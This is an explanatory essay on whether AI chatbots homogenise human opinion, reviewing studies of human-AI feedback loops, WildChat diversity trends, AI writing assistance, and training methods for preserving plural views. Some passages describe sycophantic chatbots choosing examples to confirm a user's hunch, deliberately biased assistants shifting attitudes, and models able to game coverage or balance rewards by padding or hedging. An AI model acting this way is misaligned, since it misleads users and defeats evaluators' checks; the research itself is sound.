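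Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to a person's stated precision and λ₂ the weight a person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's evidence as equal to one's own. With N−1 people, each round trip multiplies the borrowed precision by (N−1)λ₁λ₂, and lock-in follows when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The table applies the model's equations to 100 people and one AI, with equal trust in both directions. The 101 participants actually take a total of 2,020 measurements in 20 rounds and 4,040 in 40.

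| Trust in each direction | (N−1)λ₁λ₂ | Measurements one person seems to have after 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 27 | 55 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 120 | 460 |
| 0.15 | 2.25 | about 10,600 | about 35 million |

In the last row, everyone is extremely sure of an answer that mostly reflects the errors of the first few rounds, and a new measurement has almost no effect on it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the true value at or below the threshold but never above it.

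Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because 100 users meet it with trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction. But that assumes the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averages their confidence, λ₁, its trust in each user, is 1/100, the product equals λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues also note that the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large groups, because people tend to give each source less weight as the group grows.

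The model also assumes that each question has a true answer, as does the theory of Gauthier and colleagues, but contested questions lack one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population could converge on harmful beliefs about such questions, and give slavery as an example, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

Part of this mechanism can occur between one person and an agreeable chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who states a hunch and receives examples chosen to fit it. Suppose the user thinks there is a 60% chance that immigration lowers local wages, and that each supporting example is twice as likely if the claim is true. Three such examples raise the user's confidence to 92%. This would happen even if the claim were false, because the chatbot chose the examples to match the hunch.

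Qiu and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Another copy played an expert who could read the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the expert and restated their views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions started out widely spread and ended up clustered near one end of the scale.

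The instructions explain much of this result. The expert had to choose one belief from those already in the group, so it could never introduce a new view. Repeated copying also tends to eliminate views even when nobody is biased against them. The simulated people had to take an "unambiguous stance" in under ten words and could not call the issue complex. No outside evidence was added in any round. The simulation shows that a loop with these rules converges, but it is weak evidence that real people would follow the same rules.

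### What happened in WildChat

The only real-world test in the paper uses WildChat, the collection of conversations that Bhatia and colleagues used for fine-tuning. It records about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had over a year with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a third-party site. Qiu and colleagues had models extract the concepts from users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured diversity as

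$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\big[\,|T|\,/\,|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

Here |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and |T_uv| is the number in the smallest branch that contains two concepts, u and v, drawn at random from the messages. If users' concepts are unrelated, the smallest branch containing both concepts is usually most of the tree, so D is close to 1. If everyone mentions the same concept, D is 0.

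The team looked for a sudden change in the trend in diversity (D) on the dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT. For value-laden concepts, the trend turned downward at all three switches for which data existed. Over the whole year, diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones.

Most outside influences change gradually, so a sharp bend in the trend on the day of a switch to a new version suggests that the switch mattered. But the new version could have caused the bend without a feedback loop. It may differ in price, skill, length of answers and how readily it refuses requests, and any of these can change what people use it for. The feedback-loop hypothesis also requires that the new version learned users' earlier views and repeated them back to users. Qiu and colleagues have no direct evidence of this. They assume that WildChat's users resemble the people whose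 data OpenAI trained on.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the main result suggests. For the last GPT-3.5 update, two of the alternative diversity measures showed no clear change and another rose slightly. When the team followed individual heavy users and controlled for time, language and other factors, all six estimates pointed toward less diversity after updates. Only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the team's preferred measure was not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

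D also counts topics rather than the positions people take on them. If half of WildChat's users defended abortion and half opposed it, and a year later all of them defended it, D could stay the same. D could also fall because people had stopped asking about tariffs, even if nobody's opinion had changed. So the finding is little evidence of narrowing on contested questions. A better test would randomly give some users the updated model and others the old one, then ask both groups for their opinions months later. Qiu and colleagues point out that the companies that run chatbots are best placed to do this.

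### Do people who use the same models converge?

Experiments with people give clearer results, though they cover minutes rather than generations. The largest is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In its main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version from the person's stance rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written.

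Readers' impressions of the writers varied less for the AI-assisted paragraphs than for the human ones on 22 of the 29 qualities they judged. AI assistance also made the writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. All three models shifted impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, which is another sign that switching to another developer's model removes little of the tilt they share.

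How writers used the text matters most for the loop. They edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the model's version to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. A company that collected this text or these choices would have people's sincere endorsement of a model's wording, with nothing to show that the wording came from a model.

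Abdulhai and colleagues found movement toward neutrality instead. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Among those who had it write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than in the group without access, and the essays were similar to one another in meaning. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote much like the group without access. The team randomised access but not heavy use, so the difference may have arisen because people with weak opinions delegated more.

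The two studies may be compatible. Röttger's team gave the model the writer's position, and the model argued for it more forcefully. A person who asks for an essay without giving a position is more likely to get the model's default stance, which is balanced for most current systems. In both cases, the essay reflects the writer less. Abdulhai and colleagues found a shift even when models corrected essays that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Three models moved the essays in one direction, even when asked only to fix the grammar, while students' own revisions moved them in many.

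*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' own views had moved toward the side the assistant favoured. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning them about the bias did not prevent this. The researchers built in the bias on purpose, so it is unknown how much an ordinary model's mild slant would shift views.

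There is good evidence against a general convergence of opinion. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy questions with different models. The models' effects on people's views did not differ significantly, as one would expect if the models share a slant. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink, although it had in earlier experiments where people deliberated with one another. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that online political discussion became more polarised and more civil as people began to use models. Comments written with a model's help leaned toward the post they answered, so they reinforced allies and softened disputes with opponents.

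People with firm views may also resist persuasion. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots told to persuade people of a political view seemed to convince moderates more, while some people with extreme views became more entrenched. Arguments and prose seem to be converging faster than the public's votes would.

### Why a permanent slant would matter

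In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic reasons for protecting dissent. An unpopular opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes they cannot be mistaken. More often, it contains part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if the prevailing opinion is wholly right, people who never hear it challenged hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.

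If a model gives the same answer to most people who ask about immigration, and they write and vote based on that answer, the opposing case can fade even if nobody censors it. Mill also thought people should hear objections from those who believe them, not only from their own teachers, who present them alongside the refutations. A model that writes a competent case for lower immigration on request only partly meets that standard, because the user must already know that there is a case to ask for.

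A second argument is that many moral views that now seem obvious began with a few dissenters. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and submitted it to their Quaker meeting. The meeting passed it to higher bodies, which declined to act. Quakers in the Philadelphia area did not bar members from owning slaves until 1776.

An assistant trained on the opinions of 1688 would probably have treated slavery as settled. Even one built to cover a range of perspectives might have left out that year's protest against slavery, because so few people agreed with it. A model could match public opinion exactly and still be a poor source for the next such protest. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) adds that the narrowing is toward the norms of English-speaking and better-off people,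 so views that depart from those norms are more at risk.

### Reasons a slant need not last

The same history supports the opposite conclusion. Almost everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, and almost nobody thinks a model should defend it in some of its answers for the sake of balance. Mill himself expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and regarded this as a measure of well-being. But he regretted that people would lose the practice of defending these doctrines, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents.

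Whether a fall in the entropy of a model's moral answers is bad depends on the question and on how the agreement came about. People who gave up a view after hearing the arguments have learned something, unlike people who gave it up because a model's suggestions never included it. A survey can't distinguish the two groups.

Another objection is that the human judgements worth protecting are less stable than the worry assumes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people in three to five sessions which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, and repeated some cases. On average, people gave a different answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, and they changed their answers more often on hard cases. Some simplified their reasoning over the sessions, while others seemed to vary at random.

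Some of the variety in human data may be noise. Suppose 95% of people would choose patient A after reflection, but everyone gives the opposite answer by mistake 10% of the time. A single survey would record an 86–14 split, and a model that always chose A would be closer to people's considered views than one that matched the survey. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a model should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither when a person's answers change.

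This instability is not a good reason to stop worrying, though, because some people may be changing their answers after reconsidering them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which a user comes to rely on an assistant that closely fits their views, and its influence then holds them to the preferences it learned earlier. An agreeable assistant also hides the mismatch that would have prompted a correction. In the kidney example, such an assistant would keep steering people back to the answers they gave in the first session.

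The strongest practical objection is that developers can retrain a model whenever they like, and Grok's shift on abortion shows how quickly a company's models can change. Developers can also weaken the feedback loop between models and users. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give less weight to reports that only relay earlier ones, which targets the double counting in Qiu's model. In simulated loops, this training cut three measures of drift and error by 65–77% for a Qwen model and 79–91% for Microsoft's Phi. However, the people in those loops were also simulated, and the loops lasted three rounds.

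Developers who could retrain a model to remove a slant may not want to. When Röttger and colleagues chose among a model's drafts to keep the writer's stance from becoming more extreme, they cut that distortion by 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the model's text fell from 59% to 49%. They conclude that developers will have little incentive to fix the problem unless someone can separate the qualities that users like from the ones they object to. Retraining also doesn't reverse the opinions of people who have already changed their minds, or alter the text they have since published.

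Developers would also need a reference point for correcting a slant. Text and polls from before 2022 don't change, so comparing a new model with them would reveal a slant that wouldn't show up against current polls if the people using the models had already adopted it. But opinion also changes for good reasons, and a model held to the polls of 2021 would be stuck with the views of that year.

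## Ways to keep several opinions in a trained model

A developer who has chosen a reference point, whether an old poll or a new one, can change the labels, the written principles, the training reward or the way the finished model answers. Some methods preserve an existing mix of views by using a penalty to keep the split in the reward scores, including a fixed share of human data in each generation, or returning to earlier weights before each round. Others try to add variety. None of them protects default variety, perspective coverage and steerability at once.

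### Labels that record disagreement

If people supplied the labels, the easiest step is to keep every rating, as Ali and colleagues did in their most effective condition, or at least the share of raters who preferred each answer. This preserves the mix of positions the model gives by default, as long as later training doesn't shift it toward the most common ones. It requires more ratings per pair, and even with ten random raters, a view that one person in ten holds will be missing from about 35% of the pairs.

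Simulated raters might add to the judgments a small panel can supply. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers, then watch replays of their own sessions and explain their choices aloud. A model received up to eight of one annotator's past judgments and predicted whether that person would next choose answer A, answer B or neutral. It was up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a model given no information about the person. The spoken explanations helped most, while logs of how people had moved through the task often made the predictions worse.

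Annotators who diverged further from the consensus tended to be harder to simulate. A simulated panel would therefore tend to be least reliable about dissenters, the people a panel is most needed to represent. The pairs also came from a general dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, so the accuracy figures may not hold for immigration.

### Preference pairs built from surveys

A developer can also build preference data from a poll instead of from raters' judgments. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built about 500,000 preference examples from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers representative samples of people in 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, in proportion to the country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about facts, such as whether elections are fair, or habits,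 such as how often someone attends religious services.

For each respondent and group of questions, a model received the person's background and survey answers and wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would prefer and one they would reject. A second prompt expanded both replies into the style of an assistant. The team rotated among models from OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek to dilute any one model's habits. Models wrote all the text, but a real person's survey answers determined which reply was preferred. The arguments still reflect the models' assumptions, including about what would persuade, say, an elderly farmer in India.

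Agarwal and colleagues used 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe to check whether variety survived the conversion of survey answers into model-written pairs. Most of the differences between countries did. A simple classifier trained to guess a respondent's country was right 89.4% of the time from the raw survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the model-written pairs, compared with 20% by chance.

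To test variety within countries, they measured how far apart respondents from the same country were, before and after the conversion. The two sets of distances differed by only about 5% of the average distance. That is encouraging, but it establishes only that people are about as spread out as before, and not that the same people still disagree with each other. Random differences in the models' writing would also spread respondents out. A manual check of 50 examples is more direct evidence, and 98% of them were faithful to the person's answers. (The failures included a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.)

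The team then used direct preference optimization to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They scored the copies on dilemmas based on GLOBE, an older study that describes societies along nine cultural dimensions, such as how much they reward individual performance. The gap between a copy's cultural profile and its country's shrank by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three in between. In blind comparisons, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone wasn't statistically significant.

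The copies still differed from one another far less than the countries did. The average distance between two copies' profiles was 0.089, which is 18% of the 0.494 average between two countries' profiles. With supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, the figure was 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that current training methods compress diversity. The copies may instead be similar because they all began as the same model and hadn't moved far enough from it, which would explain why a second pass helped.

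PLURAL mainly protects steerability, since developers can use it to move a model toward a particular population. The data also records disagreement inside each country, but nobody tested whether a trained copy keeps it. The team scored each copy's average position, so a Japanese copy that recommended a care home every time could have scored well. The dataset also raises an ethical problem, because it includes arguments for some respondents' views that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to jobs than women. The copies' scores on gender equality barely changed, perhaps because the original model's safety training limited the effect.

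### Principles chosen by a sample of the public

Anthropic's experiment with about 1,000 American adults gave the public influence over the written principles instead of the labels. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the team chose among the 275 statements on which participants voted. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The team then multiplied together each group's probability of agreeing with a statement s:

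$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

In practice, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. Suppose the two groups make up 65% and 35% of voters. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one accept a statement, 79% of all voters support it, but it scores only 0.475 and is excluded. A statement that 86% of each group accept scores 0.74 and is included.

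*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The product stops the larger group from imposing principles on the smaller one, but it also excludes principles that only the smaller group supports. Principles in favour of higher or lower immigration would both fail. The principles that survive concern how the model should answer, such as one that answers should be "as unbiased and objective as possible".

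Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at maths and general knowledge. On OpinionQA, however, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The team attributes this to the model declining more often to give opinions, which poll respondents rarely do.

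The public's principles moved the model's default stance away from the public's own mix of opinions. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the participants had asked for an impartial model, not one that shared their opinions. But it means that a public constitution does not protect the variety of opinions in a model's default answers. The team did not measure coverage or steerability.

The public's constitution also left the labeler the discretion that Buyl and colleagues describe, because the team did not specify how to settle conflicts between principles. The team did not directly measure whether the model obeyed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

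### Rewarding answers that cover more views

A developer can also reward a model for covering several perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, started from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with perspectives written by a model and reviewed by people. They removed near-duplicates and had a model add perspectives until each situation had at least five distinct ones. They also trained a small model to score how close two perspectives are in meaning.

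Next, they fine-tuned small open models to answer in two parts, a list of perspectives and a readable summary. In the reinforcement stage, the similarity program compares the list with the reference perspectives for that situation. A listed perspective matches a reference only if each is the other's closest partner and their similarity passes a threshold. Both then leave the pool, so five rewordings of one argument can't claim five matches. Ignoring some steps in how the team scaled the first two terms, the reward is

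$$R = 1.5\times\frac{\text{references matched}}{\text{all references}} + 0.3\times\frac{\text{distinct perspectives}}{\text{perspectives listed}} + F$$

F is a bonus of up to 0.2 for correct formatting, and repetition can cancel it. If the immigration question has five reference perspectives and an answer lists three distinct ones that all match, the reward is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. Adding a fourth perspective raises the reward to 1.7 if it matches another reference, but lowers it to about 1.1 if it only rewords one of the first three.

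If the fourth is a position that nobody holds, the reward stays at 1.4. The formula doesn't discourage padding with invented views, as long as they are distinct. Wu and Bodhwani's measure of validity would detect this, but it isn't part of the reward.

Without the reward's distinctness term, answers grew steadily longer as the model tried to get more matches. Adding the term made their length level off without reducing coverage, but raising its weight to equal that of coverage cut the coverage score by about a fifth on the easiest questions.

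The table compares the trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which was not instructed to present several perspectives, with models that were explicitly instructed to do so. The first score measures how strongly answers support the reference perspectives in held-out ValuePrism situations. The second comes from an adjusted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge.

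| Model | Held-out ValuePrism (0–100) | Poole-Dayan benchmark (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructed | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped on both tests. The small model beats GPT-5.4 only on the first, whose references come from the same collection as the training data. On the second, whose viewpoints come from people's votes, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead. Models generated the ValuePrism perspectives, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these perspectives may lean toward the values of majority groups. The later model gets no credit for expressing a minority view that the generating model overlooked.

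This method preserves the range of views covered, but by default every user gets much the same survey of them. The team didn't test whether the trained models could still argue one side on request.

### Rewarding equal treatment of opposing sides

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to make models treat both political sides alike. Its test gives a model matching requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as immigration reform and border security. For example, the model might have to argue that each is wrong. One judge model compares the tone and framing of the two answers, and another scores how helpful each answer is. The two scores catch opposite ways to cheat, since a model could treat both sides alike by hedging everything, or be helpful to both by accepting every premise.

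Training uses two sets of prompts. On one set, the reward is simply a score for helpfulness. For each topic in the other set, a model first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer, called anchors. The judge then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{balance}}\times r_{\text{help}}$$

The first factor is highest at 3, and the second is zero for a broken answer and small for one that avoids taking a position. If the team had added the factors instead of multiplying them, an empty but perfectly balanced reply could still have received the full reward for balance.

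Training Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts raised its score for even framing from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for even framing and 76.3% for helpfulness. On Anthropic's paired-prompt test of even-handedness, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 82% to 98% after the training.

Written instructions achieved much less. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, its framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

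Consistency training therefore protects the ability to argue for either side equally well, which is an important part of steerability. It probably reduces variety in the model's default answers, because a reward that peaks at 3 pulls every answer on a topic toward the same point. The team did not measure coverage.

The midpoint also depends on who writes the anchors. On a 0-to-10 scale of positions on immigration, moving the anchors from 2 and 8 to 3 and 9 moves the balanced answer from 5 to 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the anchors and also served as the training judge. Phan and colleagues audited several models' anchors before choosing Gemini, but they concede that any asymmetry would become the trained model's definition of balance. The pairs involve similar choices, such as this list's treatment of empathy as the left-wing counterpart of logic.

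### Combining models at the moment of answering

A developer can seek varied opinions when the model answers, without changing its weights. The simplest way is to instruct the model to include several perspectives. A more complex method, Modular Pluralism, adds smaller models, each fine-tuned on text from a particular community or viewpoint. The main model can cover many views by summarising what the smaller models wrote, or take up one view by basing its answer on what the most relevant one wrote. The system can also match a population's mix of views by averaging the models' answer probabilities, with a weight for each community.

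*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on health questions, such as whether to refuse vaccination. It tested eight models, from Llama 2 7B to ChatGPT, all now old. A program checked what share of the relevant values each answer expressed. For the tuned versions of the eight models, the average share was 26% with no instruction, 30% with an instruction, and 20% when the main model combined six community models. Human judges and GPT-4 also preferred the instructed answers to the combined ones. Steerability was also best with either an instruction or no help.

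The coverage measure favours long answers because it checks each sentence separately. Combined answers were shorter (about five sentences on average for ChatGPT, against nearly twelve with an instruction), and the summarising model often packed several arguments into one sentence. This explains some of the gap, though the human comparisons suggest not all of it. When Fu and colleagues used a newer summarising model, the combination tied with an instructed GPT-5.4 on ValuePrism and fell behind it on the Poole-Dayan benchmark.

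The combination did relatively better at matching the spread of opinion in polls. It raised the entropy of tuned ChatGPT's answers from 0.32 to 1.06. This works because the models' answers are averaged. In the invented immigration poll, three community models that each give only one answer, weighted 55%, 35% and 10%, reproduce the public's mix exactly. The result then depends entirely on the weights, which somebody has to choose. Running seven models for every question also takes more computation than adding a sentence to a prompt.

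### What counts as balance

Every method so far needs a target, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can reach the obvious one, neutrality. Their reasons are that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, and that staying out of a dispute favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that neutrality is hard to check, because nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer or be sure of the intent behind it.

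The argument rules out perfect neutrality, but some answers can still be more slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and borrow the idea that neutrality comes in degrees from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose eight approximations of neutrality and rate each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. The table applies them to the immigration question. The third column relates each to the kinds of diversity discussed here, and the last lists the qualities on which Fisher and colleagues mark it down.

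| Approximation | What happens | Diversity it could protect | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines | None | Usefulness, control |
| Avoidance | It gives last year's visa figures | None | Clarity, control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out the reasonable positions | Coverage | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | None by itself | Safety, fairness |
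| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whoever asks | None by itself | Control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model with their own slant | Variety across users | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's overall slant | None by itself | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different models hold different views | Variety across the market | Safety, clarity |

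Uniform neutrality gives up the least on this scoring, but a model could satisfy it by telling everyone that admissions should rise. It protects well against flattery but does not prevent narrowing. For a public assistant, reasonable pluralism by default, with competent one-sided arguments on request, seems the best fit. It would give up default variety, which matters least to an individual user as long as each answer sets out the range of views.

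Reasonable pluralism still risks false balance, as Sorensen and colleagues noted, and the rewards for coverage and symmetry could both encourage it. The coverage reward gives equal credit for every reference perspective, however weak. The symmetry reward favours the midpoint between two anchors, even though Phan and colleagues' own list of biased techniques includes giving equal weight to unequal arguments.

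One remedy is to vary the values in an answer while keeping the established facts fixed. VITAL's entry on refusing vaccination lists three values: health, autonomy and a duty to protect others. An answer can present all three fairly without casting doubt on whether vaccines work. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's principles behaved a little like this. It declined more political questions than its counterpart, but it explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the counterpart refused to discuss the topic. Values and facts are harder to separate on immigration, since people also dispute the facts about wages and housing.

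Models usually do the scoring as well, and a judge's slant can pass into a later model, as any labeler's can. Agarwal and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5 Mini, against two stronger models and found very close agreement, but three models with the same slant would agree just as closely. Phan and colleagues took more care. They trained with Gemini, evaluated with GPT-5.5, and report that other judges ranked the models in the same order, but the order could be the same even if every judge put the balanced point too far left.

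The remedy is to ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer represents their view. The blind comparisons in PLURAL came close to doing this, but 52 of the 68 evaluators in India were under 30 and 53 were men. Recruiting a politically balanced panel would cost more, but the panel would only have to check a sample of the judge's scores.
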